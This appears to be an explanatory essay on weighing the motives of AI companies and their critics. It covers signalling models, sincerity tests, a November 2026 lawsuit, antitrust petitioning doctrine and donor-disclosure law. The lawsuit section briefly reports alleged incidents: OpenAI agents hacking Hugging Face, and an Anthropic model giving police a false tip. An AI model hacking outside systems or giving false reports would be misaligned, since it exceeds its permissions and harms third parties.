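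The limit of 1/4 on how biased a useful adviser can be applies only to this version of the model. More generally, talk can carry more information when the two sides want similar things, but even then it can carry none. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* that all such models have an outcome in which listeners ignore everything and speakers have no reason to choose their words carefully. If the public decided that all warnings about AI were hype, even honest experts could end up in that position.

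An adviser who always wants the same thing can still be useful on some questions. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products and the buyer will take at most one. The buyer has no reason to believe the seller's claim that both are excellent, but can believe the seller about which is better, because the seller earns the same from either. That comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. The same logic would apply to a safety group that could raise as much money from a campaign about biological weapons as from one about cyberattacks. Its claim that both are urgent might deserve some doubt, but its opinion about which is worse would be more credible. That opinion would be less credible if a large donor cared about only one of them.

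The model fits AI companies imperfectly. It assumes that lying carries no penalty, but a company that lies to its shareholders can face lawsuits. It also assumes that the government knows the adviser's bias, but officials disagree about whether strict rules would enrich Anthropic or ruin it.

### When rivals bring out the truth

Speakers have less freedom to mislead when listeners can check their evidence. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's model, in which speakers face no direct penalty for lying, with an older line of research in which speakers can withhold evidence but can't lie about it. Milgrom and Roberts's *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) uses the second approach to examine the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out the truth.

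They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is well informed and skeptical enough. Suppose a hospital knows that Northgate has tested its chatbot but hasn't published the results. Northgate would publish if the chatbot had made no errors, so the hospital assumes that it made at least one. But then a company whose chatbot made only one error would also gain by publishing, because the hospital would otherwise assume something worse. The same reasoning applies to two errors, then three, until only the makers of the worst chatbots stay silent.

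This works only if the hospital knows that the test results exist and understands what Northgate wants. Most patients don't know this much, but a rival can make up for it. If Pell and Northgate publish each other's errors, a patient who simply reads both will learn about both sets of errors. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can reduce or remove the need for a skeptical audience if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision-maker is trying to help the parties. In other situations, the decision-maker needs both competing sources and considerable skepticism.

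The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica explain that this result depends on at least one party wanting the truth known, whatever the truth is. Even fierce competitors may not meet that condition. If Northgate's and Pell's chatbots both recommended dangerous doses for people with kidney disease, neither company would want to bring it up. A pharmacist with no chatbot to sell might, which is one reason to want critics from outside the industry.

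A rival also needs access to the evidence to be a useful critic. AI developers can test each other's public models, but they rarely see each other's internal research or unreported accidents. Their criticism is more useful when the facts or law are already public. Meta had an obvious commercial motive for asking California's attorney general to stop OpenAI's restructuring, but he could check Meta's argument about charitable assets for himself.

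### Tests of sincerity and how they mislead

When people can't check a claim, they often look for signs that the speaker believes it. These signs can't prove the claim, because sincere people are often mistaken, but they can help us decide how much weight to give the testimony.

If a speaker held a view before having a stake in it, that is one sign that the stake didn't produce the view. Elon Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, more than a year before OpenAI existed. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which began a lawsuit against five AI companies, quotes both statements.

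A statement made before the speaker had a stake can still mislead, because people sometimes see a business opportunity before they take it. Altman said in 2015 that, before AI ended the world, "there will be great companies created". A stake acquired later could also keep someone from dropping an opinion that the evidence no longer supports. An old fear of AI doesn't show that the speaker is sincere about a rule proposed ten years later.

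Another sign is a costly signal, a sacrifice that someone would not make unless they held the belief they profess. For example, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his stock options vested. But some sacrifices are investments. A researcher who gives up $2 million in shares and then raises $5 million for a new safety company may end up better off. The sacrifice also has to be large relative to the person's wealth. A gift of $1 million from someone with $1 billion is the same share of their wealth as a gift of $100 from someone with $100,000.

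Even a ruinous sacrifice proves only that a person believes a claim, which may still be false. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller gave away their possessions or left their crops in the fields because they expected Christ to return on October 22.

People also tend to trust a speaker who asks for a rule that would bind the speaker too. Anthropic and Musk both get some credit for backing bills that covered their own companies. But a rule that covers every company can still hurt some much more than others. This test also can't help us judge most critics of AI companies, such as parents or truck drivers, and we shouldn't doubt them just because a rule for AI developers wouldn't bind them.

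A critic who applies the same standards no matter which company benefits is less likely to be working for one of them. When Musk sued OpenAI, Public Citizen published a statement titled *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*, which on its own could suggest that the group was allied with Musk. In August 2025, however, a coalition letter that Public Citizen listed among its own filings urged the White House budget office to keep Musk's chatbot, Grok, out of the federal government. Two weeks later the group again opposed OpenAI's restructuring, and in November it demanded that OpenAI withdraw its video generator, Sora 2. It has also accused OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft of hypocrisy, in *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*.

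Criticizing every AI company equally shows consistency, but a fair critic might not do it. If one company's products are much worse than the others', an honest person will criticize that company more. A group that does criticize them all equally could still have a sponsor in another industry, such as publishing.

The most useful test is independent confirmation, because it helps show whether the claim is true as well as whether the speaker is sincere. In the earlier example, one warning from a speaker who profits from alarm raised the estimated chance of a serious risk from 30 to 39 percent. Four such warnings would raise it to 68 percent if the speakers had reached their conclusions separately. That is slightly higher than the estimate after a single warning from someone with no stake.

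But if all four speakers were repeating the same report, the chance would still be only 39 percent. A long list of endorsements can therefore be much weaker evidence than it seems. The opposite mistake is to dismiss a claim for lack of outside confirmation when nobody outside the company has had access to the evidence.

### The November 2026 lawsuit

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which runs Musk's AI business, in a state court in San Francisco. The plaintiffs were Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. As Swenson reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), they asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. They relied on a California law against unfair business practices.

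Their complaint blames OpenAI for its agents' July hack of Hugging Face, and Anthropic for a false tip that one of its models gave the Philadelphia police. It also quotes the companies' leaders on the danger of their own products, and adds that "science and independent experts" support their warnings. A court can investigate the incidents without considering anyone's motives. But the leaders' forecasts are testimony, and they are much more persuasive if the leaders were speaking against their own interest.

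Rivalry among the five companies can't easily explain this lawsuit. If Musk, Anthropic or any of the others were secretly paying for it, they would be paying to shut down their own AI development. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, is with Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025 over suspected links to Musk. The group is now helping to sue Musk's company as well as OpenAI.

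A company could in theory sponsor a lawsuit against itself as a disguise, but this might be expensive. If there were a 1 percent chance of the court granting an order that would halve the value of a $1.5 trillion company, the expected loss would be $7.5 billion. A sponsor that thought the case was hopeless would worry less about this loss, but would also have less to gain from paying for the case.

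Other lawsuits have targeted only OpenAI. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), Florida sued the company in June and asked a judge in September to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October. An OpenAI spokesman said the company would work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry – not just one company". These lawsuits could help OpenAI's competitors, but the states alleged that ChatGPT had harmed their residents, which is an ordinary reason to sue OpenAI. The choice to sue one company is therefore weak evidence of a commercial motive. A lawsuit against all five companies is fairly good evidence that the plaintiffs are not trying to help one of them.

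The choice of defendants still does not rule out a commercial interest behind the case. If the five had to stop, developers that the nonprofits did not sue, such as Mistral in France, Moonshot in China and smaller American companies, would have a chance to catch up. Businesses that AI threatens would benefit too. The list of defendants also does not show who funds the plaintiffs or who is paying for the case.

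The nonprofits also have their own interests. A lawsuit against five famous companies brings publicity, which can bring donations. The nonprofits also had to claim a stake in the case, because private plaintiffs must show some loss of money or property to sue under this law. They told the court that they had diverted resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. The judge can't tell from these interests whether the companies' models are dangerous enough to justify an order, or whether stopping five developers would make the world safer if others carried on.

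### Mixed motives

The same person can be both the Baptist, who supports regulation on principle, and the bootlegger, who profits from it. Finding a commercial motive therefore doesn't show that a principled one is fake, though accusers who look for a critic's "real" motive often assume it does. Someone might take a job at an AI company because they fear what AI could do, and ten years later own shares that are worth more when other people have the same fear.

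Asking speakers about their motives may not help, because people are often wrong about why they did something. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right about four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. An executive who sincerely denies thinking about the share price could be making the same kind of mistake.

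Sometimes, though, a speaker may have no single real motive. Suppose Northgate's chief executive supports a testing law that would save patients and also hurt Pell. The executive would support it for either reason alone, whether profit or concern for patients. Once we know that, there doesn't seem to be any further fact about which reason was the real one.

In other cases, neither reason would have been enough without the other, so it makes no sense to ask which one was responsible.

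The problem is worse with companies because they consist of many people. Suppose Northgate has nine directors. Four vote to support the law because they think it will save lives, three vote to support it because they think it will ruin Pell, and two vote against it. The motion passes seven to two, but neither group of supporters had the five votes needed to pass it alone. Each director may have had a clear motive, yet there is no good answer to why Northgate supported the law.

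Motives still matter, and they still differ. An executive who would stop supporting the law as soon as it stopped hurting Pell is different from one who would support it at a loss of $10 million a year. Legislators who have to rely on Northgate's advice would learn more by asking what the company would do if safety and profit conflicted. Its past choices when they did are some guide, though a company that gave up $10 million for a principle might not give up $1 billion.

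## What can the law do about self-interested or hidden campaigning?

American antitrust law lets a company campaign for a rule in the hope of ruining its competitors, even if it hides behind groups that look independent. Other laws make some sponsors identify themselves, but mostly when they spend money on elections.

### The railroads and the truckers

In the early 1950s, railroads were losing long-distance freight to trucks, and a "Fair Truck Bill" in Pennsylvania would have let trucks carry heavier loads. Twenty-four eastern railroads paid a public relations firm, Carl Byoir & Associates, to campaign against trucks. The firm produced most of the campaign's material but made it look like the spontaneous opinions of independent citizens and civic groups, a method known as the third-party technique. The governor vetoed the bill.

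Truck operators and their trade association sued the railroads under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. The trial judge found that the railroads' only purpose was to destroy the truckers as competitors, and that they had deceived public officials. The judge's order effectively stopped the railroads from making any public criticism of truckers, even under their own names.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961). It reasoned that the Sherman Act restricts what businesses do to each other, not what legislatures do, and that if a legislature may pass a law that hurts truckers, people must be free to ask for one.

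The justices thought this freedom couldn't depend on motive, because people who hope to profit from a law often supply much of the information that governments need. A rule based on motive would also stop them from speaking about the laws that affect them most. If a legislature refused to hear from any company with a stake in an AI testing law, it would shut out most of the people who know how long the tests take.

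The Court agreed that disguising the source of a campaign "falls far short of the ethical standards generally approved in this country", but said the Sherman Act "condemns trade restraints, not political activity". The truckers had used the technique too, by getting people in other industries to lobby legislators without revealing who had asked them to. Every public relations firm the railroads interviewed had proposed using it.

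*Noerr* doesn't prevent Congress from requiring the sponsors of hidden campaigns to name themselves. The Court was interpreting an antitrust statute, and it left open whether the First Amendment, which protects speech and the right to petition the government, also protected the railroads.

### When asking the government for help is a sham

The Court left an exception for a campaign that is a "mere sham" to conceal direct interference with a competitor's business. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, it applied similar reasoning in 1972 to trucking companies accused of conspiring to keep rivals from using courts and agencies.

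Lower courts disagreed about what counted as a sham until the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* in 1993. The owners of a Palm Springs hotel had rented movies on videodisc to their guests. Eight film studios, which also sold movies to hotels, sued them for copyright infringement and lost. The owners argued that the lawsuit was a sham meant to suppress competition.

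The U.S. Supreme Court set a two-part test. First, the lawsuit must be so baseless that no reasonable person could expect to win it. A court may consider motive only if the lawsuit meets that standard, and it then asks whether the company was using the legal process itself, rather than the result it requested, to harm a competitor. The studios' lawsuit was clearly not baseless, because courts elsewhere had accepted similar copyright claims. The hotel owners therefore had no right to search for evidence of the studios' intent.

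Suppose Northgate, the invented chatbot company, complains to a regulator that Pell's chatbot lacks a certain license, knowing that no such license exists. Pell has to delay its launch for six months while it responds. The complaint is probably a sham, because Northgate is sure to lose but gains from the delay. If Northgate reports a real error in Pell's doses, the complaint is not a sham, even if Northgate's executives wrote to each other that it would put Pell out of business. Proving a sham only removes Northgate's protection, so Pell would still have to prove that Northgate had violated antitrust law.

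Few of the disputes over AI come close to meeting this test. Musk lost his case against OpenAI, but his claim is hard to call baseless, because it reached a three-week trial and failed because he missed a deadline. Meta's letter to California's attorney general asked for something Meta actually wanted, and relied on a rule about charities that the attorney general took seriously.

AI companies may jointly ask Congress to limit the speed of AI development. But the protection for petitioning probably wouldn't cover a private agreement to slow down before any law required it, even if the companies wanted such a law. The Court pointed out in 1993 that it had refused to excuse otherwise illegal agreements just because the parties hoped to influence the government.

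### What the public can see now

Disclosure laws cover some kinds of campaigning much better than others.

| Record | What it shows | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying reports | Clients, lobbyists, spending, subjects and bills | The client's position and most appeals to the public |
| Super PAC reports | Donors and payments | The people behind a nonprofit donor |
| 501(c)(4) tax returns | Total income and the group's own grants | Donors' names |
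| California ballot committee filings | Contributors and the committee's sponsor | Work done outside the committee |

A campaign like the railroads' could stay largely out of federal lobbying reports, which generally don't cover efforts to persuade the public. The reports must name an outside organization that pays more than $5,000 a quarter toward a client's lobbying and actively helps direct it. But a company can pay for lobbying by a group it already agrees with and not appear in the report, because it has no need to direct the work.

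A super PAC must name its donors, but a donor may be a 501(c)(4) group that doesn't name its own. The government may not know who funds that group either. In 2020 the Internal Revenue Service stopped requiring most nonprofits other than charities to report their donors' names, according to the Institute for Free Speech's *Americans For Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). The institute favors donor privacy and welcomed the change.

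Super PACs must also report whom they pay. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission about American Mission and Think Big, the Republican and Democratic arms of Leading the Future. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reported that each had sent more than 90 percent of its spending to a separate Delaware company, over $10 million in total. The two companies had registered on the same day and gave mail centers as their addresses.

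Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) alleges that the companies the super PACs paid were shells set up to hide how the money was being used. A campaign may have ordinary reasons to hire one contractor to manage everything, so the complaint depends on whether the companies are genuine businesses. It concerns where the money went, since the main donors were already public.

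The names of contractors can still help reveal who is behind an ad. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* explains that most political contractors work consistently with one party. A group that pretends to belong to one party could therefore reveal the deception by naming contractors who work with the other.

California's rules on ballot measures are stricter. A committee that gets at least 80 percent of its money from one organization must put that sponsor in its name. The state's Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) also publishes the ten largest contributors to each committee that raises $1 million or more. The FPPC's *November 2026 Pending & Circulating Ballot* includes a committee called "Alliance Against Corporate Abuse, sponsored by Consumer Attorneys of California", so anyone who reads the name can see that lawyers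 fund it. One of that committee's contributors is itself a political committee, and the list also names the law firms that were its top donors.

The same list shows that OpenAI gave $10 million to the committee for a chatbot safety measure and was its only large contributor. But its coalition hadn't mentioned the company in emails to child safety groups.

### Why the law lets donors stay anonymous

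Some gaps in disclosure law are deliberate. In the 1950s Alabama demanded the names and addresses of all the NAACP's members in the state. The civil rights group handed over almost everything else the state wanted, but a court fined it $100,000 for withholding the lists. Members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced threats of violence.

In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the NAACP because exposing its members would probably make it harder for them to promote beliefs they had a right to hold. But three years later the Court voted five to four to uphold a law that made Communist organizations give the government their membership lists, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

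The U.S. Supreme Court extended this protection to large donors in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California had required charities to give its attorney general the names and addresses of their major donors, partly to help investigate fraud. The state was supposed to keep the lists confidential, but some had leaked, as UC Davis School of Law's *SCOTUS Invalidates California Political Donor Disclosure Requirements* notes. The Court said a disclosure rule like this must be closely related to an important public purpose and narrowly tailored to it. It found, by six votes to three, that California's rule was not narrow enough.

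The two groups that brought the case were conservative, but the ACLU, the NAACP's Legal Defense Fund and the Human Rights Campaign supported them in a joint brief, *Brief Amici Curiae of the American Civil Liberties Union*.

Private citizens can also use donor lists to intimidate donors. Bradley Smith, in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, describes a group that took names from public campaign finance reports in 2008 and wrote to nearly 10,000 conservative donors. The group threatened to publicize them if they kept giving, and hoped for "a chilling effect that will dry up contributions".

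An engineer at an AI company who gives $500 to a group that wants to shut the company down has a good reason to stay anonymous. The public would learn much more from the name of a company that gives $10 million, and that company has much less to fear from being named. A disclosure rule that applies only to large gifts can protect the engineer while still naming the company, although it would also name a few rich individuals who may have reason to fear retaliation.

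Groups can now go to federal court sooner to challenge officials' demands for donor lists. In 2023 New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed First Choice, a religious organization that counsels pregnant women, for 28 categories of documents, including the names and employers of most of its donors. Lower courts said the group couldn't sue in federal court until a state court had ordered it to comply. In April 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules for First Choice in landmark donor privacy decision* (2026). The justices held that such a demand can discourage donors as soon as an official makes it, even if only the government would see the names.

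Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026) is right that the Court's ruling makes investigations harder. But the ruling only let First Choice, a group of crisis pregnancy centers, challenge a subpoena for its donors' names. It didn't decide whether the subpoena was lawful. An attorney general who suspected that Musk or Anthropic was secretly funding an AI group could still investigate, but would be wise to ask about the suspected sponsor instead of demanding every donor's name.

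### Proposals for more disclosure

The Supreme Court has been friendlier to disclosure in elections. In *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision that let corporations spend unlimited sums on elections, it also held by eight votes to one that the government can make political spenders name their donors. The Court reasoned that disclosure lets voters "give proper weight to different speakers and messages", as quoted by the Brennan Center, which supports stronger disclosure laws. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in the California case, suggested that the majority's reasoning might eventually threaten election disclosure laws, according to SCOTUSblog's *Divided court invalidates California donor-disclosure rules* (2021).

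In its September 2026 report on the AI industry, the Campaign Legal Center asked for rules that make it easier to "follow the money" and for better enforcement of super PACs' independence from candidates. It also wanted to overturn the legal framework that allows unlimited spending. It argues that a few companies and investors are drowning out everyone else with views on AI. The group considers overturning the framework the most important change because disclosure would help voters see this happening but wouldn't shrink the companies' advertising budgets.

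A bill in Congress would strengthen disclosure of election spending. *The DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Whitehouse's office, puts secret election spending at $1.9 billion in 2024, up from less than $5 million in 2006. The bill would require any organization that spends more than $10,000 on elections to name donors who gave it more than $10,000. It would also prevent donors from hiding by passing money through one group to another, and require political ads to identify their top funders.

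The bill would have made a difference in 2026, when Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to a super PAC without naming most of its own donors. It aims to expose the sources of such transfers. It would also strengthen the ban on foreign election spending and extend it to state and local referendums. Investigators would have a clearer law to use against any Chinese money spent on the data center votes, though they would still have to find it.

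The bill would let a group pay for its election work from a separate fund and name only that fund's donors. This exception protects people who want no part in election campaigns. But a company could stay unnamed by paying for the group's research and salaries, which would free other donors' money for elections. Anthropic's restricted gifts to Public First Action may have had a similar effect.

The bill also wouldn't cover much of the hidden campaigning over AI, because it is mainly about elections and judicial nominations. The influencers whom Build American AI paid to praise American technology didn't need to mention a candidate. The bill also wouldn't cover a group that lobbies a state legislature about OpenAI's structure, or a coalition that emails charities asking for support. A law that required paid advocates to name their main funder when they contact officials or recruit allies would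 be more useful in these cases. But it would regulate more ordinary political speech, so courts might be less willing to accept it.

### Suing to get a donor list

A company that can't find its critics' donors in public records may try to get their names through a lawsuit. Musk's company X, formerly Twitter, sued the watchdog group Media Matters in November 2023, accusing it of manipulating images to make X look full of neo-Nazi content and to drive away advertisers. X then asked for the identity, residence and donation history of every Media Matters donor. A trial judge ordered the group to comply, partly because it had ignored an earlier order to search for and list the relevant documents.

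In October 2024 the Fifth Circuit appeals court put that order on hold, saying in *X Corp. v. Media Matters for America* (2024) that the request for every donor was out of proportion to the needs of the case. The judges doubted that X needed the name of every small donor to show that Media Matters had acted maliciously and made money from it. They worried that people could use the list to harass donors, and noted that Musk had promised to "pursue" anyone who funded the group. *5th Circ. Questions X's Need For Watchdog's Donor Lists* (Brewer, 2025) reported that judges again worried about the effect on free speech at a hearing in February 2025.

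The Fifth Circuit relied on ordinary limits on evidence-gathering and avoided the constitutional question. That question is harder when a private company wants donors' names, because the Supreme Court's donor cases involved demands by governments. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which supported Media Matters, several appeals courts recognize a First Amendment privilege in private lawsuits and require the party seeking the names to show an unusually strong need for them. In *Feldman v. AZ* (2017), a federal judge in Arizona applied that privilege and refused to make one side hand over its documents.

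These limits don't protect every conversation with a donor. The Fifth Circuit thought Media Matters' communications with donors about X or Musk could be relevant to the case. OpenAI's request for any record of money from Musk was similarly limited to what it suspected. But its request that a small nonprofit identify every donor was much like the one the Fifth Circuit rejected.

### Which tools reveal money, motive and merit

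Disclosure laws are good at revealing money when they cover the spending and someone enforces them. They don't require donors to say why they gave, and donors could easily fake a reason. Lawsuits are better at revealing motive because they can force people to produce private messages and answer questions under oath. But they are slow and expensive, and a company can use them to burden honest critics. When a lawsuit alleges that a petition was a sham, the court may never consider motive, because a judge must first find the petition baseless.

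Even a full trial may not produce good evidence of motive. In *Noerr*, the trial judge found that the railroads wanted only to destroy the truckers. The U.S. Supreme Court examined the record and found no evidence for this except that the railroads had sought laws that could hurt the truckers' business. That evidence showed who would benefit from the laws, but not why the railroads had sought them.

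None of these tools was designed to judge whether a proposed rule is good. Disclosure officials check whether reports are complete, and judges in sham cases decide whether a legal claim was reasonable. The Supreme Court left the weight limit for trucks to Pennsylvania's legislature and governor, and the state later raised it.

Whatever their motives, the railroads had a reasonable argument about truck weight, because heavy trucks do damage roads. Between 1958 and 1960, engineers in Illinois drove loaded trucks around test tracks until the pavement wore out. Their results suggested that doubling the weight on an axle does roughly 16 times as much damage. Legislators needed that figure whether or not they knew who had paid for the campaign, and had to weigh it against the cheaper freight that heavier trucks would bring.
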